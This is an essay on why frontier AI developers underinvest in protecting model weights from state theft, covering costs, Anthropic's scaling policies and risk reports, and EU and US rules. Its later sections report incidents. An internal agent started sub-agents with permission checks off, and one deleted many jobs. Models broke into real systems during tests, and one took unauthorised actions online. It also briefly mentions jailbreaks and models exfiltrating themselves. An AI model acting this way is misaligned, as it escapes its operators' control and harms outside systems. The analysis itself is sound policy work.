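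Using AI for security work could make a large difference to software, but a model can't construct buildings, shorten the years between designing a chip feature and receiving the chip, or access government files on job applicants. Attackers will also use AI. According to IFP's essay, they are likely to adopt new tools faster because they don't have to wait for evaluations and approvals.

Sharing the cost may reduce it more reliably. A chip that protects weights needs designing only once, however many developers use it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It places a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth in importance and partnerships between government and developers sixth. Gekker and colleagues want public money for measures that single companies "cannot justify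 commercially", so they in effect agree that the market won't supply these measures. The paper discloses that several of them work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from some of the recommendations.

In the table's second case, SL5 gains the developer $80 million a year, so its price would have to fall by 92 percent to change the result.

### The value of a research lead

The second premise looks much weaker for a model that a developer keeps to automate its own research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5. Rivals can't imitate such a model from its answers, which stay inside the company, and no free model offers the same thing, so theft may be their quickest way to catch up.

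If a developer's lead in automated research were worth $20 billion and a theft would destroy a quarter of that value, the developer would lose $5 billion, twice the $2.5 billion loss at which SL5 becomes worth buying. It would then buy SL5 out of self-interest alone, even if the harm to others were ten times as large as its own loss. The second premise could therefore be true without supporting the conclusion, because the developer's decision depends on the size of its own loss, not on its share of the total harm.

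Sabotage adds to that loss. If a state ruins a training run, the developer must pay for the run again, even if nothing was stolen. But some sabotage is hidden. IFP's essay gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in a model and saves it for a war, which doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

This is the best objection to the argument, but it is weaker than it may seem. It holds only if the developer believes that a theft would shrink its lead, and a state that steals a model may lack the computing power to do much research with it. The developer might also decide that a weaker defence is enough. If SL4 cut the chance of a theft from 50 to 25 percent for $300 million a year, moving to SL5 would cost another $700 million a year and lower the chance by only 15 more percentage points. That would pay only if a theft would cost the developer more than about $4.7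 billion, so a developer could have good reason to defend itself against states and still stop at SL4.

### Governments and banks as customers

Some customers fear attacks by states and have money to spend on security. A defence ministry that relies on a model for planning, for example, would want to be sure that no foreign intelligence service had altered the model. NIST issued draft guidance on the security of AI data centres in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing, suggests that this guidance may become part of the requirements for selling to federal agencies.

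A bank that uses an AI developer's service mainly wants to keep its own documents secret and the service running. A theft of the model's weights normally affects neither. The bank's demands would push the developer to protect customers' data, which helps secure the weights only where the same defences cover both. Demands from a ministry worried about tampering would do more to protect the weights, since an intruder who can change them can often copy them too.

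*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that customer demand makes AI developers invest enough in safety. In the paper's economic model, one company supplies an AI to several competing businesses, which bear the cost when the AI makes a harmful mistake. They pay more for a safer AI, so the supplier invests in safety even if the mistakes don't hurt its own reputation. But it may still invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. The paper considers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and excludes catastrophes. The incentive to prevent theft of an AI's weights should be weaker still, since most victims of such a theft never bargain with the supplier.

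The network in the SL5 draft has no parts that the public can reach, so customers could not use a model on it in the ordinary way. A government might pay for a copy at its own isolated site. That would protect the copy, but the developer would still have to protect the original.

### Rivals and the weakest developer

A developer that slows down to protect itself could lose customers to one that doesn't. If SL5 delayed each new model by a month, and the developer of the $10 billion model lost a fifth of its sales during that month, each delay would cost it about $167 million. If every developer adopted SL5 at the same time, they would all be a month late and most of that loss would disappear. The fourth premise is therefore about a developer that adopts SL5 by itself, and a rule or agreement that bound every developer could make it false.

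A developer with SL5 could plausibly gain an advantage over rivals without it if a state sabotages the rivals' work. Theft from a rival, however, can also harm the developer with SL5, because a state that wants a leading model can steal it from whichever developer guards it worst.

Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each faces an independent 50 percent chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The state then has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one of them. If one developer adopts SL5 and cuts its own risk to 10 percent, the state's chance falls only to about 78 percent. If all three do, it falls to 27 percent. The first developer to pay for SL5 therefore gets little for its money, much like a firm that shares a network with an unprotected neighbour. A developer far ahead of the others avoids this problem, because no rival has an equally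 good model to steal.

### Security and the race between developers

Some people question whether SL5 would be good even if developers could be persuaded to pay for it. *Hot Take*, a forum post, argues that if anyone could steal any model, companies would invest little because nobody would profit from training one. If theft were impossible, whoever first built an AI with general human-level abilities could dominate everyone else, which would give companies and countries a huge incentive to race. Each step towards better security might therefore speed up a dangerous competition.

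The post also raises an objection to its own argument, which implies that investors should have refused to fund AI developers whose models a state could steal. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The losses in the table suggest that investors can expect a good return despite weak security, because a state that uses a stolen model in secret takes no customers. For the same reason, securing a model against this kind of theft would add little to the incentive to race.

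The worry makes more sense for automated research, where a secure lead could be worth a great deal. If a developer would buy SL5 out of self-interest, SL5 would also give it a stronger reason to race. But theft can intensify a race too, by giving the leader a competitor only weeks behind. Ladish doubts that people willing to steal a model would be careful with it, and thinks many would try to make it more powerful. The post concedes that the case for better security is much stronger for readers who mainly worry about misuse.

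Even a developer that wants SL5 for its own benefit may want it too late. According to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the developer's private reason to pay grows as that point approaches. But it has to order the chips and design the buildings years earlier, when a state could still steal its main product without the developer losing many customers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

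## What AI developers have promised and what they have reached

A developer could avoid this timing problem by promising, well in advance, not to build a certain kind of model until it can protect that model. Anthropic has made unusually explicit promises of this kind and rewritten them several times, so we can see how its promises changed as the danger came closer.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not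 yet know what models several generations away would need. (The ASLs are Anthropic's own. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two cover different attackers.)

Such a pledge makes security worth more to a developer. The model in the earlier example earns $10 billion a year, and without the pledge, weak security costs its developer money only if someone tries to steal it. Under the pledge, weak security also delays the launch, which costs about $27 million a day. A security programme that costs $300 million a year would pay for itself by avoiding an 11-day delay, even if no one ever tried to steal the model.

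When it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and that other companies would adopt similar policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of the original. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost to the company reasonable.

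But a company can change such a pledge. Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight trust. No customer or regulator has to agree. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy. A company that cared only about profit would rewrite its pledge if a delay would cost it $800 million and the rewrite would cost it $100 million in lost trust.

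### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its list of policy updates as a minor revision to a footnote.

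The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Anthropic worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage the work, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

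The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, since anyone with an account can attempt one, but the point about employees is weaker because one thief is enough. If 50 employees could copy the weights and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it is about 5 percent. If that person posted the weights online, millions of people could use the model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared from a jailbreak. The developer couldn't recall the weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak after discovering it.

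The argument about research models leaves out a rival's motives. A state that is behind in AI would have a strong reason to steal a model that speeds up research, whether or not the model misbehaves.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out who remained outside the standard:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider
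- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process model weights

Anthropic counts anyone who has lasting access to such systems, or can request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. The term therefore depends on access rather than skill at spying. ASL-3 doesn't cover a researcher who can request an afternoon's access, even if he has never stolen anything and would do it clumsily. SL3 does cover insiders like him, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

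### The dispute over cloud companies

Critics have argued that Anthropic doesn't meet even this narrower standard, because its weights sit on other companies' computers. In February 2026 its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. ASL-3 is supposed to protect the weights from corporate espionage. Google develops its own leading models, so it seems the standard should cover an espionage team there, or at Amazon or Microsoft, but Anthropic can hardly stop attackers who control the buildings and machines where the weights are stored.

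Anthropic's best defence is that the standard excludes insiders who can reach the systems that process the weights, so the dispute depends on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic may well comply, but only because the standard does not require protection against some of the people best placed to copy its models. If they are outsiders, the standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights against them. The policy at the time required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its criteria, which suggests that it could not leave those environments out.

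An outsider can't settle the question without seeing the contracts and the cloud companies' own controls. Anthropic has reported some failures to follow the policy, such as finishing one round of capability tests three days late in the policy's first year. But the lapses it listed all involved tests of what its models could do, which would not have shown whether the weights were safe.

### Why Anthropic split its promises in two

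Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had proved to be a poor trigger. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Such ambiguous results had not persuaded other companies or governments to act, and the US government had given priority to growth and competitiveness.

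Anthropic also thought a single company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of security, and cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was out of reach for now. It says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is essentially the premise that a developer with SL5 loses ground to rivals without it. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since it excuses the company from some expensive work, but a leading developer's view of its own competition is still useful evidence.

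The policy sets out the two kinds of promise side by side. The table shows the policy's security provisions for three of its capability thresholds.

| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security at about SL4 |
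| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious research projects on security; central records of all critical AI development, which AI checks for threats | Security at about SL4; controls on insiders, up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the two higher thresholds. It also wants developers of models that can automate research to show that stealing such a model won't help even groups backed by "top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. SL4 seems too low for this aim, because it is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that could replace the whole research staff of a leading AI company would surely be a top priority for any such state. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because nobody can yet build SL5. It adds that the right level depends on how capable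 the likely attackers are.

Anthropic's recommendations also would not require developers to defend against anyone bound by a credible safety regime that covers the whole industry. Developers could save a great deal of money if every country with a first-rate intelligence service joined such a regime, but a state could join and keep stealing in secret.

Anthropic doesn't promise SL5 because there are limits to what one company can do. Those limits are a weaker explanation for why it doesn't promise SL4, which it recommends to everyone. The cost of acting alone probably explains that better.

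In its own plan for the highest threshold, Anthropic mostly promises effort. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects, which it calls "moonshots", and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The projects may prove valuable, but launching them does not in itself make the company harder to steal from. Anthropic publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It says these are not hard commitments, though it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it.

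### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic also makes conditional promises. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will hold back until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

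The promise to match competitors is a sensible answer to the problem of the two firms on a shared network, because a developer that says "I will if you will" gives its rivals a reason to go first. But every rival must satisfy Anthropic before the promise takes effect, so one secretive competitor could keep that from ever happening. If there were four rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of satisfying Anthropic, all four would do so only about 41 percent of the time.

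Anthropic's promise about a lead binds the company only as long as it stays well ahead of its rivals. A rival can release Anthropic from the promise by catching up, which it could do by stealing Anthropic's model.

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to put significant effort into copying a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost. This could spread cheap improvements through the industry, but Anthropic says it won't necessarily delay a model to adopt one.

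The two promises that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept overall progress constant. That makes sense if the main danger is runaway acceleration, which Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture, but it makes less sense for theft. If AI doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers while a chip shortage halved the value of that output, Anthropic's progress would stay the same. A state with plenty of chips could still double its own progress by stealing the model.

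### Are changeable promises worth having?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to how developers treat their own thresholds. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks a commitment is useful because it binds a company when the company would rather make an exception, and because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons for one. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in the same month it activated it. This fits the pattern, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have failed to meet the standard.

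He doesn't want the rules to be permanent, because a company that could never loosen a rule would be unwise to adopt a strict one. He also expects developers to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. On this view, a policy is a rough guide to what a company cares about, and its exact wording matters less.

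That may be good enough for deciding whether to release a model, because managers can look at the model and change their minds within a day. It works badly for security against states, which takes years to prepare.

### The August 2026 risk report

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The second, published in August 2026, reports on February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again listed cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 covers, and again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met the higher standard of protecting against the excluded attackers.

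Anthropic names ten measures that protect its model weights, as it had in February. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Staff can connect only from approved devices, using a physical security key, and those with special privileges must prove their identity again every hour. Limits on outgoing data make a theft of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Anthropic's systems should also reject stolen passwords and other credentials used from an unapproved network.

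These measures would make an attack considerably harder for a criminal, but they are much less drastic than what the SL5 draft requires. Outsiders can't judge how well they work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures and did not reveal which six. The company has good reason to hide those caveats, since an attacker could learn from them, but a customer would need them to compare Anthropic with a rival.

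Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to become harder. It is adding computers at several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI is improving faster than defences are. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse a model or imitate it using its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic's products illustrate this last problem. The company restricted its Mythos 5 model to invited users because the model was so good at hacking, and released Fable 5 to the public. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 is safer because it runs with more filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights and ran them without the extra filters would have Mythos 5.

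In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get into models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took any model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

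In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A program that copied files instead of deleting jobs would have been much harder to notice.

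The report also describes Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic rates it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

Model 2 is an early example of a model whose value to its developer comes from the work it does inside the company. If the earlier argument about research leads is right, Anthropic should be willing to pay more to protect Model 2 than to protect a product of the same quality. Its security standard still did not cover attacks by states. This doesn't refute the argument, since Model 2 may be too small an advance to give Anthropic a lead worth billions of dollars. But it suggests that a developer won't raise its security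 to SL4 or SL5 as soon as it has a better model than the public can use.

### The ratings of December 2026

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

The word of two unnamed people is weak evidence for a precise rating, since they may have seen the same assessment, and RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher levels require. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, made a similar judgment on the record, saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The rating also fits what Anthropic had written in August, since an organisation that excludes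 employees with access to the weights from its security standard would probably miss part of SL3.

Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarises replies from both companies, neither of which disputed the rating. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced threats from states. It called protecting leading models a matter of national security that would require cooperation between the public and private sectors. OpenAI said that securing its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which used AI.

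If the rating is right, a leading intelligence service could steal these weights with a standard operation rather than one of its rare top-priority ones. RAND puts the budget of a standard operation at up to $10 million, which is at most 1 percent of the cost of training a $1 billion model.

The public would also have more to lose than it did a year or two earlier. US officials had recently disclosed that the two companies had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. The officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread, but someone who stole such software could harm many people who had never bought anything from either company.

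Rosen also thinks better protection could slow research. She wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, much as it already does for contractors that handle classified work. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the developers could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

The December coverage described weak defences but reported no theft. That is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic had found out about its contractors only because an outsider told it.

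The rating is close to the level of security that Jeffrey Ladish guessed in 2024 a developer would reach out of self-interest. It doesn't show that developers will stay at that level, because both companies were growing quickly and a security programme takes longer to build than a model. The strongest evidence of what they intend is that Anthropic has not unconditionally promised to go further.

### What made the companies act in 2026

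Both developers did make sacrifices for security in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, where that work did not meet strengthened security controls, according to Reuters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A delay of a few weeks can hurt a company in a close race. Anthropic had also given up sales by keeping Mythos 5 from the general public.

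Incidents best explain the timing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during tests. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but an outside company had set up the tests incorrectly. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test the institute ran.

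Anthropic's routine monitoring didn't catch the first three incidents, and the earliest, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The company began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted the search, which covered 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet.

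The sharply worded letter is also evidence of political pressure, and a company that receives such a letter may well expect a law to follow. But Anthropic had already started its search and its pauses before the letter, which cites the company's post of 31 August. It may have acted early to head off regulation, though in February it had described federal politics as unfavourable to safety rules. Fear of regulation probably did more to strengthen the response than to start it.

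There is less sign that customers demanded this security, and one of Anthropic's measures goes against what some of them want. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks that look harmless one request at a time, but some customers had chosen the service because it kept no data. Anthropic's partial answer is that it has caught criminals using a customer's stolen account to attack that same customer. Keeping data can therefore protect the customers who object to it, though they may not know this.

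The Financial Times described the danger that a foreign service might steal the companies' models, but the companies paused because the models might break into other people's systems. Some defences work against both dangers. Limits on outgoing data, for example, would hinder a spy trying to copy a model as well as a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer. Other defences help mainly against one. Vetting employees does not restrain a model, and an employee with access to a model's weights could steal them even if its answers are filtered.

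When an AI breaks into a stranger's computer, there is a victim who can complain, a known date and often a log. The developer then faces headlines, letters from Congress and perhaps a lawsuit, so it soon suffers for much of the harm done to others. The theft of a model creates no such pressure until somebody discovers it. Four months after the pauses, the two companies' reported protection against states was still at or below SL3. That is too little time to build a secure data centre or obtain a new chip, so the rating is weak evidence of whether the summer's work will eventually help.

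## What laws and government buyers require of AI developers

Neuberger's remark that developers should be required to do more doesn't specify what a law should demand. A law could require developers to publish their security plans or to reach a certain level of security. A developer could meet a publication requirement by truthfully describing a plan that would stop only criminals. Requiring a level of security is stricter, but it accomplishes little unless the law specifies which attackers the developer must withstand and somebody checks whether it can.

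### An "adequate level" in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes close to setting a required level of security. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* explains that this protection should, if appropriate, cover a model's entire life.

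The article doesn't specify which attackers developers must protect against, so one reader could take "adequate" to mean SL2 and another SL5. American nuclear law also requires adequate protection, but the regulator describes the attackers in its design basis threat.

In Europe, a developer has a large say in which attackers it should defend against. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer expects. A developer therefore has to plan for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to claim that they don't expect this, since both have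 publicly discussed the danger.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code also calls for background checks on staff and regular reviews by outside security experts. But ALLAI (2025), a Dutch group that works on responsible AI, points out that the right measures depend on the Security Goal. Developers set this goal themselves, and a lower goal is easier to reach.

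The main check on a signatory's security is the Model Report. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory must use this report to explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models, how its defences meet its security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It must also justify any substitutes for the code's listed measures and pass on any reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

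The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. This is an advantage over Anthropic's public risk report, whose readers can't see the caveats on six of its ten security measures. For its most capable models, a signatory generally has to update its report to the Office at least every six months, and it must do so sooner if something, such as a serious incident or near miss, undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable.

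A signatory must provide a Model Report when it puts a model on the market, so a model kept inside the company, like Anthropic's Model 2, may never need its own report. The company must outline what it plans to develop over the next six months, but the outline gives little information about how well the company protects its existing models.

Signatories must also watch for serious incidents in police reports, the news and social media, and tell customers and other outsiders how to report one. This could alert a developer to breaches it has missed, as when an outsider told Anthropic about its contractors. It will seldom reveal a spy who has copied a model and used it in secret.

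Developers don't have to sign the code, because the law lets them show compliance in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, accessing models or recalling them until 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may shape expectations around the world. If so, other countries may also let each developer decide whether to expect attacks by a state.

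### American laws, tests and purchases

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop, and it does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, builds on California's approach.

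SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives the developer's promises some legal force, but it also makes modest promises safer than ambitious ones. A developer that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 has broken the law, even though it is more secure than a developer that complies by promising SL2 and reaching it.

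By May 2026 every major American AI developer had agreed to let the federal government test its models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for risks to national security.

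These agreements were voluntary. The tests cover what a model can do, so a model could pass all of them while stored on a poorly guarded server. The results are still useful for security because they indicate how much a thief would gain by stealing the model.

As a buyer, the government could ask for more security, but federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud services it has already approved. Mitch and colleagues note that this lets developers sell to agencies without applying the full set of government security controls to the systems where they build the models. As a result, the developer's original model may lack the protection that the agency's copy has.

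In the defence act that became law in December 2025, Congress tried to raise the Pentagon's demands by telling it to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include that framework in contracts. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended outside audits under CMMC, its cybersecurity programme for contractors, which suggests that strict checks on AI suppliers could also be hard to sustain.

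| Instrument | What the developer must do | Attackers it must withstand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Reach an "adequate" level | None named | European Commission |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Set a goal, reach it and report on it | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the developer expects | Outside reviewers and the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Insiders and outsiders of unstated ability | State attorney general |
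| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Give the government access to models before release | None, because the tests concern what the model can do | CAISI |

None of the four makes a developer withstand a leading intelligence service whatever its own plans say.

### RAND's four options

In their 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues outlined four ways to strengthen security at American AI developers and rated each one.

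| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

Congress would set mandatory standards by law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce them. The institute would sort developers into tiers by the amount of computation used to train their models. Developers in the strictest tier, above 10^26 operations, would have to admit inspectors, report significant incidents within 72 hours and submit to attacks by government testers.

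One sample requirement is to keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, copying or tampering with model weights. Taken literally, this demands at least SL5, and perhaps more security than anyone can build. But Mitch and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean SL3 and SL4, which would exclude a leading state's top-priority operations. An actual law would have to specify which state attacks developers must stop, because otherwise a developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on SL4 and still break it.

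The proposed fines begin at $10 million for critical violations and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. If that limit applied afresh each year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $400 million a year. In the earlier hypothetical example, SL4 cost $300 million a year and SL5 an extra $1 billion. The developer would save money by reaching SL4, but paying the fine would cost less than reaching SL5.

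The regulator could also stop a developer from training or selling a model until it fixes a critical problem. This power is far stronger than the power to fine, because at the earlier figure of about $27 million per day of delay, a suspension of more than about five weeks would cost the developer more than even SL5.

Authorisation for federal use is the only one of the four options that explicitly aims at SL5. A developer would need a level between SL1 and SL3 for a model that handles personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for secret intelligence. An accredited assessor chosen by the developer would check its security, and the developer would have to renew its authorisation, perhaps every two years.

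If SL5 costs a developer an extra $1 billion a year and protects little else that the developer values, federal contracts for secret work have to bring in nearly that much extra profit to justify the expense. The government may also hesitate to withdraw an authorisation once its agencies depend on a model. For example, it kept buying Microsoft's GCC High despite years of doubts about the service's security.

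Under industry certification, developers would form an organisation, agree on standards, hire outside auditors and publish a list of who had passed. They know their own systems better than a regulator does and could update the standards faster. However, an AI developer without a certificate would lose mainly some of its reputation, whereas a merchant that doesn't meet the card industry's requirements can lose the ability to take cards. Mitch and colleagues expect the organisation to keep its standards fairly lenient so that members don't leave. They are also less sure of the burden than the table suggests, since they rate it as moderate in a more detailed comparison in the same study.

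Voluntary cooperation has no common standard to enforce. The government would offer help and each developer would decide how much of it to accept.

These ratings are judgments about how the options would probably work, not measurements of how often attackers break in. Mitch and colleagues say that companies under existing security programmes publish too little data for firm conclusions about which approach protects best. They interviewed 17 people in early 2025, few of whom then worked at AI developers. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

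The high rating for mandatory standards also depends on the regulator having enough staff and keeping its legal powers. The office that enforces America's health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches and complaints rose sharply. The government lost the power to enforce mandatory security standards at chemical plants in 2023, when the law behind them expired.

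### What only a state can supply

The government may know which companies a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into and how. A developer can't buy that information, though it can buy guards, locks and better software.

An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, which companies can often find for themselves. Managers lack an assessment of whether a state wants their models and how hard it will try to get them. If managers think there is a 10 percent chance that a state will attempt a theft when the true chance is 80 percent, the potential loss in their Gordon-Loeb calculation will be one-eighth of what it should be.

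The government could give threat assessments to employees with security clearances, who would have to read them in a secure room and could tell few colleagues what they had learned. Or it could remove the secret sources and send out a short summary. More people could use the summary, but it might leave out the most convincing evidence. Neither approach helps if the warnings are vague or too numerous. In a 2019 survey of organisations that used threat information, fewer than one in five named a government programme as their main source.

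Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chris Meserole, who heads the forum, described its sharing agreement to Congress in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked the government to clarify what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Using existing channels would be quicker, but a company outside the forum could miss a warning that it needs as much as the members do.

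Private employers also can't easily vet people as well as the state can. The government could offer full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, but only American citizens qualify. It could instead check for ties to foreign intelligence services and leave the decision to the employer. That might work for foreign researchers too, though officials would need new legal authority. A simpler service would compare a list of names with security databases and return a pass or a fail. Chemical plants once used a similar check, which found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism among those seeking access.

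Even a good check will flag many innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose four of a developer's 2,000 employees are spies, and the check catches half the spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag two spies and about 20 innocent people. If the developer moves all 22 to other work, it loses ten good researchers for each spy it stops, and two spies remain. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate someone than to dismiss them.

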